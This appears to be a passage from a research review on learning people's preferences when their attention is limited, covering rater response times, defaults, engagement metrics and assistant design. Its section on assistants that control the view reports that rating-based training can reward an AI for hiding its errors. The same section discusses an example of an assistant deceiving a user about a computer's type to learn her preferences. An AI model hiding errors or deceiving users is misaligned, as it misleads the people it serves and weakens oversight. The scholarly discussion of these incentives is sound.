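Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the rater failed to resolve. That seems too hopeful for some hidden differences. The bars were in plain view, but a tenant comparing two summaries of a lease may read both carefully and still not know that one omits an expensive clause. Only differences she notices can affect her running total, so she will choose as if the summaries were equally good, and take as long as she would if they were. Response times can show that a rater skimmed, but not that a careful rater missed something.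 An eye tracker might do better if it showed that the tenant never looked at the relevant paragraph of the lease.

A rater may also be slow because she answered the phone, reads slowly, or is cautious and so sets a high threshold. Reading time alone could hide the signal. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, while the whole range in the experiment with the bars was 0.8 seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable times, which may be hard to get from crowd workers whose focus varies.

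*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to allow for such differences by comparing response times only within groups, such as one rater's own answers, and by using only their order. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83% as many comparisons as a standard Bradley–Terry learner to do equally well. With real ratings of AI answers from 227 crowd workers, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that asking raters to also say how strong each preference was and justify it may have obscured the signal.

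Using agreement among the four people who rated each pair raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement doesn't help when raters miss a difference, because those who overlook the missing clause will split evenly between the summaries.

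### Decisions that expose a trade-off

Engineers can also be more selective about which decisions they learn from. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) argues that people reveal more about what they want when they decide without all the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so that decision gives no evidence of how an official weighs freedom against public health. Officials may well disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result, so each official's decision is evidence of how they weigh the two.

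Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose the loss from treating someone who is not having one is c, and the loss from failing to treat someone who is having one is 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 10% risk regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

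The learner estimates c by finding the level of risk at which the doctor's decisions change. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the doctor's threshold are only a tenth as common, the learner needs about 740. If every diagnosis is certain, the learner can't estimate c this precisely, however many decisions it observes.

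The method can also work when a doctor ignores some of the information. Suppose the full set of tests puts a patient's risk at 60%, but the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which suggest 5%, and sends the patient home. If the learner assumes she read everything, it will infer that c is above 0.6, and so that she minds an unnecessary treatment more than a missed heart attack. If it is told which measurements she used, it will infer only that c is above 0.05. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, with this information, the learner can estimate c about as easily as it could for a fully attentive doctor. Without it, the learner can consider several possibilities for what she used, but it needs many more decisions and a further technical condition must hold.

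These assumptions are demanding. The learner has to know how likely a heart attack is given any set of test results, and the doctor has to make the best possible use of whatever she looks at, with no random errors. Uncertainty therefore helps only when the learner knows what the person was uncertain about. The woman on the slow road also decides under uncertainty, but that doesn't help a learner that doesn't know what she believes about the fast road.

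### Paying and helping raters

Companies could pay raters more, give them more time, ask them narrower questions or let an AI system help them. There is little evidence on how time and pay affect people who rate AI answers, and Xing leaves the effect of evaluation time to future experiments. Caplin and Dean's experiment with coloured balls is a rough guide to the effect of pay. Students' accuracy rose from 62% when they were offered $2 to 77% when they were offered $30. The same $30 could have been split among fifteen students at $2 each. If their errors were independent, the majority would have been right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for one student offered $30.

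On those figures, money is better spent on hiring more raters than on paying each one more, unless raters tend to make the same mistake, which hiring more of them cannot correct.

AI help has a clearer effect, though it depends on how much of the AI's answer people see. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct. On the sentences where the AI model was least confident, it was right 60% of the time and unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. When the model's verdict was right, raters who saw it along with the evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time. Raters who saw a debate or only search results did no better than unassisted raters when the model was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the help.

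The 86% covers only sentences the model judged correctly. The model misjudged the other 40%, so this kind of help improves overall accuracy only if raters still get more than 44% of those right.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 low-confidence questions, the sort that most need human judgement. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance. Any over-reliance was fairly mild, since there was no sign that people did worse than they would have alone.

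The same study also tried narrower questions, asking people to answer parts of each problem without seeing the AI's answers. Both the asymmetry and the benefit disappeared. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 25.1 points lower than when they saw the two answers, which puts it about 8 points below their accuracy with no help.

The more an AI helps raters answer a question, the more it may steer their answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the point of involving a person. Researchers can detect this in fact-checking by counting errors. It would be harder to detect in ratings of taste or values, where nobody has a list of right answers, and a learner could record the AI's opinion as the rater's preference.

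### When the assistant controls the view

An AI system that helps people judge also influences what they see. Lang and colleagues showed that training on ratings can reward an assistant for hiding its errors. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant would still hide things if it had exactly the same goals as the person.

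In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, so the assistant has to learn it. *Observation interference* occurs when the assistant takes an action that leaves the person with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

An assistant that shares the user's goal often does best by being open with her. Suppose an assistant installs a program with a 50% chance of success, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log of the installation, she should not run the experiment, because she would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant switches on the log, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the log, even though it shows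 her when the installation has failed.

An assistant can serve a person better by hiding information if she simply picks what she likes best, without considering what her choice will teach it. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user cares a lot whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors or for ordinary ones, but little about who made the processors. Both computers available today are of the ordinary kind, so if the assistant described them accurately, her choice would reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which kind of computer she prefers, and the assistant can use that when it schedules later jobs for her. The deception does her little harm, because she is nearly indifferent between the two computers she could actually get.

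Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because she has the information the assistant lacks. The incentive also disappears if she uses her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer to signal that she prefers graphics machines, but hardly anyone would do that.

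Communication always takes some effort for a person with limited attention, and Emmons and colleagues point out that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome. But this does little to justify giving her a fake choice, which also takes up her time. In their example, the assistant could instead ask her once which kind of computer she generally prefers.

Human error creates another incentive to hide information. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she gains 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the manual tells her that the settings differ by only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she always expects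 a difference of 4 and is wrong only 2% of the time.

The summary works by hiding that some choices barely matter. Emmons and colleagues intend the example to show that simpler information can make a decision easier, which is surely true of long manuals. But the Boltzmann rule leaves out the effort of choosing. If she makes more mistakes when little is at stake because she has sensibly decided that care is not worth the effort, tricking her into taking more care could make her worse off.

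A simulation shows how much the assistant's estimate of β matters. A shopper picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities that range from 0 to 1. She can see one quality of every product, and the assistant can see the other quality of only two. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. That raises the average value of what she gets from 1.00 to 1.21. But a careful shopper who could see all five would average 1.33, so an assistant that mistook her for a careless one would make her worse off. It would also be slow to detect the error, because someone with only one product to choose from can't show that she chooses carefully.

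### Decisions nobody has time to review

Asking questions can help a lot when people update infrequently. In the earlier subscription example, one review in which the customer decided to keep the service was as informative as about 20 months without a cancellation, so a well-timed reminder to review it could save a learner a long wait. The reminder works only if she actually reconsiders, and each one takes time she might prefer to spend on something else.

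Limited planning is harder to overcome with better questions. Asking a chess player which move she prefers does not help her see further ahead. An assistant could show her the position each move is likely to lead to and ask which position she prefers. Her answer would depend on the assistant's forecasts, which she may be unable to check.

However good the questions are, a person will not have time to answer all of them. Suppose an assistant makes 300 small decisions a day on someone's behalf, and she needs a minute to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take five hours. If she can spare ten minutes, she will see about 3% of them, and the assistant has to infer what she would have thought of the rest. It can use the ten minutes better by picking decisions where it cannot predict her answer. To apply her answers to the other 290, it still needs a model of why she gave them, including how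 closely she looked at each decision.

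## Should a system follow the choice people made or the one they would make with full attention?

An assistant with a perfect model of someone's attention must still decide whether to follow the choice she made or the one she would make with full attention. Suppose the phone customer could save $30 by switching plans, but comparing the plans would take an evening that she values at $40. With full attention, she would switch. But she was right not to compare the plans, because after counting the evening she is $10 better off keeping the one she has.

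Now suppose an assistant can compare the plans for her. She no longer bears the $40 cost of comparing them, so switching becomes the better choice. Even if she spends a few minutes, worth $3, approving the change, she gains $27. She had kept the old plan to avoid the comparison, and an assistant that mistook this for a preference for the old plan would cost her money.

The same inaction can also be a mistake. If the saving is really $300 and she guessed $30, an evening of comparing would have left her $260 better off. She acted sensibly on what she believed, but she would surely want someone to correct the belief. The effort of comparing plans is also unlikely to explain losses as large as the roughly $2,000 a year in Handel's insurance study.

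These cases are fairly easy because everyone agrees that more money is better. Many phone and website settings are harder to judge. For example, a video app uses each person's viewing history by default to choose videos and advertisements, and one user has never opened the page where she could turn this off. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding what a system should do for her.

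### Respecting the choice as it stands

One tradition in economics holds that a system should be very reluctant to infer a "real" preference behind a person's choice. Whoever does so has to guess, and may impose what they would have wanted themselves. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Douglas Bernheim favours a standard that "respects choice directly", without assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify.

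*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard for ranking options by the choices people make. Roughly, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she always chooses tea over coffee, whatever the time of day or their order on the menu, then tea counts as better for her. If she chooses whichever is listed first, the standard ranks neither above the other. The paper shows that, under weak assumptions, these rankings are never circular. No other standard can tell more options apart without sometimes overruling a choice.

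This caution means the standard often gives no answer. If the user of the video app would keep the setting at its default, whether on or off, a designer can't use the standard to decide which default is better for her.

Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, in which an analyst discards choices made under conditions known to impair judgement. For example, an analyst might discard what a customer bought when a website hid the full price, and find that her remaining choices agree with one another. This works when other choices remain. If never having seen a setting counts as an impairment, the analyst must discard the only evidence about this user, because she has made no other choice about her viewing history.

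Someone also has to decide which conditions impair judgement. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences cannot settle this or what "full information" means. A fully informed version of the user might have read the privacy policy, or she might also have talked to someone whose viewing history had leaked. The two versions could choose differently, and picking between them requires a judgement about what matters in a person's life. The objection is sound, but it is weaker in some cases than in others, since hardly anyone would dispute that a customer who misread a price was choosing badly.

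Fear of paternalism is a weak reason to leave alone the setting the user never opened. The app's designers chose that setting, so a system that treats it as the user's decision is deferring to them, and their interests may differ from hers.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, discuss almost the same case, in which an internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising. In their example, 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out.

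Goldin and Reck assume that a default can only pull people towards itself, so anyone who goes against it must have chosen deliberately. The 40% who opt in want to share their data, and the 35% who opt out want to keep it private. The remaining 25% follow whichever default they meet. Of the 75% who would choose the same way under either default, 53% (40 in 75) want to share.

The calculation does not require anyone to choose twice, as long as customers are randomly assigned to defaults. This is an advantage over Bernheim and Rangel's standard, since companies and researchers usually observe each person under only one default.

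The default most affects the 25% of customers who follow it, and so far nothing is known about what they want. Depending on their wishes, between 40% and 65% of all customers want to share. The figure is 53% if those who follow the default are like everyone else, but people who ignore a privacy setting may well differ from people who change it.

To learn more about them, Goldin and Reck suggest finding something that makes people less susceptible to the default without changing what they want, such as less time pressure. Suppose the company tries a simpler settings page and gets these results.

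| | Original page | Simpler page |
|---|---|---|
| Agree when they have to opt in | 40% | 42% |
| Agree when they have to opt out | 65% | 57% |
| Want to share, whatever the default | 40% | 42% |
| Want privacy, whatever the default | 35% | 43% |
| Follow the default | 25% | 15% |

The simpler page led another 10% of customers to choose for themselves, with 2% choosing sharing and 8% choosing privacy. If the 15% who still follow the default have similar wishes, a fifth of them, or 3% of all customers, also want to share, which brings the total to 45%. This estimate suggests that most customers do not want to share their data, contrary to the first.

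Goldin and Reck applied their methods to records of employees joining a workplace pension, where some had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol, so those who would make the same choice under either default were not typical. Under assumptions that Goldin and Reck consider plausible, most employees wanted to enrol, but those likely to leave the firm within two years were disproportionately inclined not to.

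These assumptions can fail, which can mislead a preference learner. If some customers distrust companies so much that they reject any default, the default no longer shifts everyone's choices in the same direction. Suppose 40% of customers always share, 30% follow the default and 30% do the opposite. The company would see 70% sharing under either default, even if only the 40% who always share wanted to.

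The method also assumes that people who choose consistently choose correctly. Someone who thinks the setting affects only which videos she sees, when it also affects advertising, may agree under both defaults and be wrong both times. The woman who has never heard of the fast road is consistent in the same way.

Goldin and Reck use "preference" to mean which option a person would rather end up with, ignoring the effort of getting there. In this sense, the phone customer prefers the new plan, even though she was right not to spend $40 looking for it. This preference is the one an assistant needs if it can do the work itself, but it is the wrong one for judging whether she made a mistake.

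A model in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* does include the effort of choosing. People in the model choose actively only if they expect to gain more than some threshold, which for the phone customer would be $40. So the user who has never opened the settings page may expect to gain little by opening it. That would somewhat reassure a designer who fears that the default is doing the user great harm, but only if the user has a reasonable idea of how the app uses her history.

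The estimates give only a probability that this user wants to share. It is 53% if she resembles the customers who chose for themselves on the original page, and 20% if she resembles those who started choosing when the page became simpler. These figures are a good basis for picking a default for millions of people, but a much weaker one for concluding what one person wants.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

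The app also has evidence about this user from how long she watches. If she watches more when the app personalises her videos, its designers might conclude that she wants the setting on.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this conclusion could be wrong even if the company cares only about her happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

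Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the current item, and whenever an item appeals to it, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and correctly foresees how often the impulsive self will take over. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while she still wants to watch.
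- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is enjoying the content. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. Therefore

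average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, she stays away and both averages are zero. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v fixed at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Her welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
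| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Her viewing rises with each row of the table until she suddenly quits. As long as a visit still does her some good, the platform can lengthen it by making the content slightly more moreish. If moreishness is all it can change, viewing peaks when a visit is worth exactly nothing to her, which here happens at 15 items.

Longer visits can also reflect higher welfare. If p is 0 and the platform finds content that holds her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, she watches ten items and her welfare doubles to 20. She would also watch ten items if q stayed at 0.8 and p rose to about 0.83, but her welfare would be 5. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases from the lengths of her visits alone.

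Viewing time and welfare can also diverge without moreishness, as when a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series that takes more time to teach the same thing. In the model, such content has a higher q but a lower v. If q is 0.9 and v is 1.5, she watches ten items with a welfare of 5, although nothing has tempted her to stay against her will. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises viewing is worse for her than the best available, it is either more moreish or of this long-winded kind. If little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising viewing time does her little harm.

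A platform can learn more by asking users. Suppose they say they want to watch five items per visit but watch ten. In the model, the five extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is about 0.83. A platform can also check whether users are happier after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Surveys produce far less data than viewing records, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to check when the viewing records are trustworthy.

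Minimising regretted viewing would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never visits has nothing to regret. The same change can help users on one platform and slightly harm them on another. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder to take a break, which has no value in itself, does not hook the user and leaves her interest in the content unchanged. When p is 0.9, the reminders cut her average visit from 14 items to about 10 and raise her welfare from 1 to about 5. When p is 0, they lower her welfare from 10 to 9.4.

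Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones to follow. This seems right for someone who regrets watching three hours of videos, but less obviously so for someone who says she wants documentaries but enjoys comedies. The model also assumes that the reflective self knows how much she will benefit from a visit on average, so she never visits a platform that makes her worse off on average. A real user who underestimates how long she will stay could end up below the zero shown in the table.

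The user of the video app watches more with personalisation on, but on this account that is no evidence either way about whether she wants it. Asking her a short question at the end of some visits would be more useful.

### Feeds built from what people say they want

Several experiments have compared the two kinds of evidence on real platforms. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

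Users rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The extra time therefore came with almost no improvement in users' own ratings of the tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

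Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of the roughly twenty they saw. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated wishes may include hearing mostly from those who agree with them, and a system that follows those wishes will give them that too.

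When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. This tie-break adds a goal that the users had not asked for. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and the algorithm had already picked half of them, so a feed drawn from a larger pool might behave differently.

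Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants prioritised values such as accuracy and diversity. They found their own feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds also had more reliable news sources.

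This is suggestive, but the study selected people who already said they wanted one thing and clicked on another, and it excluded four who showed no such gap. Choosing for somebody else may also bring out better intentions than choosing for oneself, so a person who eats chips might still serve a friend salad.

The two goals do not always conflict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test on a short-video platform, in which a ranking system learned from users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires as well as their behaviour. Over seven days, both satisfaction and viewing time rose. This fits the case in Kleinberg and colleagues' model where better content lengthens visits. However, a week is a short time to notice regret, and in their model moreish content also raises viewing until people leave.

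### Preferences that appear only when someone asks

All these methods assume that the user has a preference about her viewing history for them to find, but she may not. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often construct a preference on the spot, as some raters do. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They can also rank the same options differently depending on whether they are asked to choose between them, rate them or price them.

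Asking people what they prefer can also change what they want. After making a choice, people tend to value what they picked more and what they rejected less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is a way of intervening in it.

The app could ask, "May we use your history to find videos you will like?" or "May we record what you watch and use it for advertising?" Both descriptions are true. If the user agrees to the first and refuses the second, more attention might resolve the conflict, or it might only make her feel torn. If she is left torn, there is no choice she "would make with full attention" for a system to discover. The non-attitudes in ratings of AI answers raise the same difficulty.

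This objection applies to some decisions more than others. The phone customer's wish for $30 doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Even someone with no opinion about viewing histories may have long-standing views about privacy or advertisers. Kanwal and Tran themselves distinguish passing wants from goals, sense of identity and lasting values. An assistant that knows a user's lasting values could explain how the setting relates to them, which is less arbitrary than picking one wording and recording the answer.

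### The preferences of a user or the standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recommends resource-rational models for inferring what people want, partly because such models allow for mistakes and give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. But the paper denies that satisfying the inferred preferences should be an AI system's ultimate aim.

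A preference ranks options without recording why. Someone may keep her viewing history private because she values independence, or because she shares a television with her children. These reasons lead to different choices about the next setting, so a system that knows only the ranking will generalise badly.

Some choices also have no correct ordering. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, a person can stay in a democracy where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. A learner that assigns each option a single score has to represent her as preferring one or being indifferent.

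The third reason is that preferences change. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can reasonably aim for what she would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it does not cover changes that leave the person neither better nor worse informed. Suppose that after two years of personalised videos, the user has developed a taste for exactly what the app shows her and now wants the setting on, though she would have wanted it off before. More attention will not settle which preference the system should follow, and a system that follows the later one has an incentive to bring it about.

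Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. They suggest that such an assistant would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and respect the person's deeper values and those of other people. They do not object to learning a reward function for a narrow job such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily say how much they would pay for quality. On their view, ordinary preference learning suits the phone plan but not an assistant that manages someone's affairs for years.

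A defender of preferences can reasonably reply that people have preferences about how an assistant treats them, as well as about phone plans. If a user wants to make her own decisions about privacy, or hates it when software changes things behind her back, a learner can count that among her preferences. And if the standards for a good assistant come from people's judgements of assistants, those people may skim, follow defaults and overlook consequences, just as raters do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so it would need a model of the user's limits under either view.

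This reply only partly resolves the disagreement. A system that respects a user's independence only because she prefers it loses that reason if her preference changes, and the system may be able to weaken that preference. An agreed standard would give her independence some protection against this.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between treating raters' judgements as evidence and treating them as authority. Evidence matters because of what it reveals and can be wrong, while a decision made with authority counts because of who made it, even if others think it mistaken. Coyne doubts that a single rater has authority over how an AI system treats everybody. But a user has a much stronger claim to authority over decisions about her own viewing history.

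If she had opened the settings page, read it and left personalisation on, her decision would have had that authority, and an assistant that thought she was wrong should have argued with her instead of changing the setting. She has never opened the page, so changing the setting would not overrule a decision she made, but she has not authorised the assistant to change it either.

The obvious solution is to ask her, but on a purely preference-based view the assistant should ask only if the answer is worth her time. Suppose that having the setting wrong is as bad for her as losing $6, and answering a question is as bad as losing $1. If the assistant is 70% sure that she would want personalisation off, switching it off without asking has an expected loss of $1.80, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, the expected loss is only $0.60, so it should not ask. Someone who gives weight to her authority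 to decide would still want the assistant to tell her what it had done and make it easy to undo.

With hundreds of such settings, even brief questions would add up. She could instead tell the assistant once which kinds of setting it may change without asking. This takes much less attention than reviewing the settings, and she still decides how much to delegate. After a few years, that permission would itself be an old, unreviewed choice, so the assistant would need to ask her to renew it.
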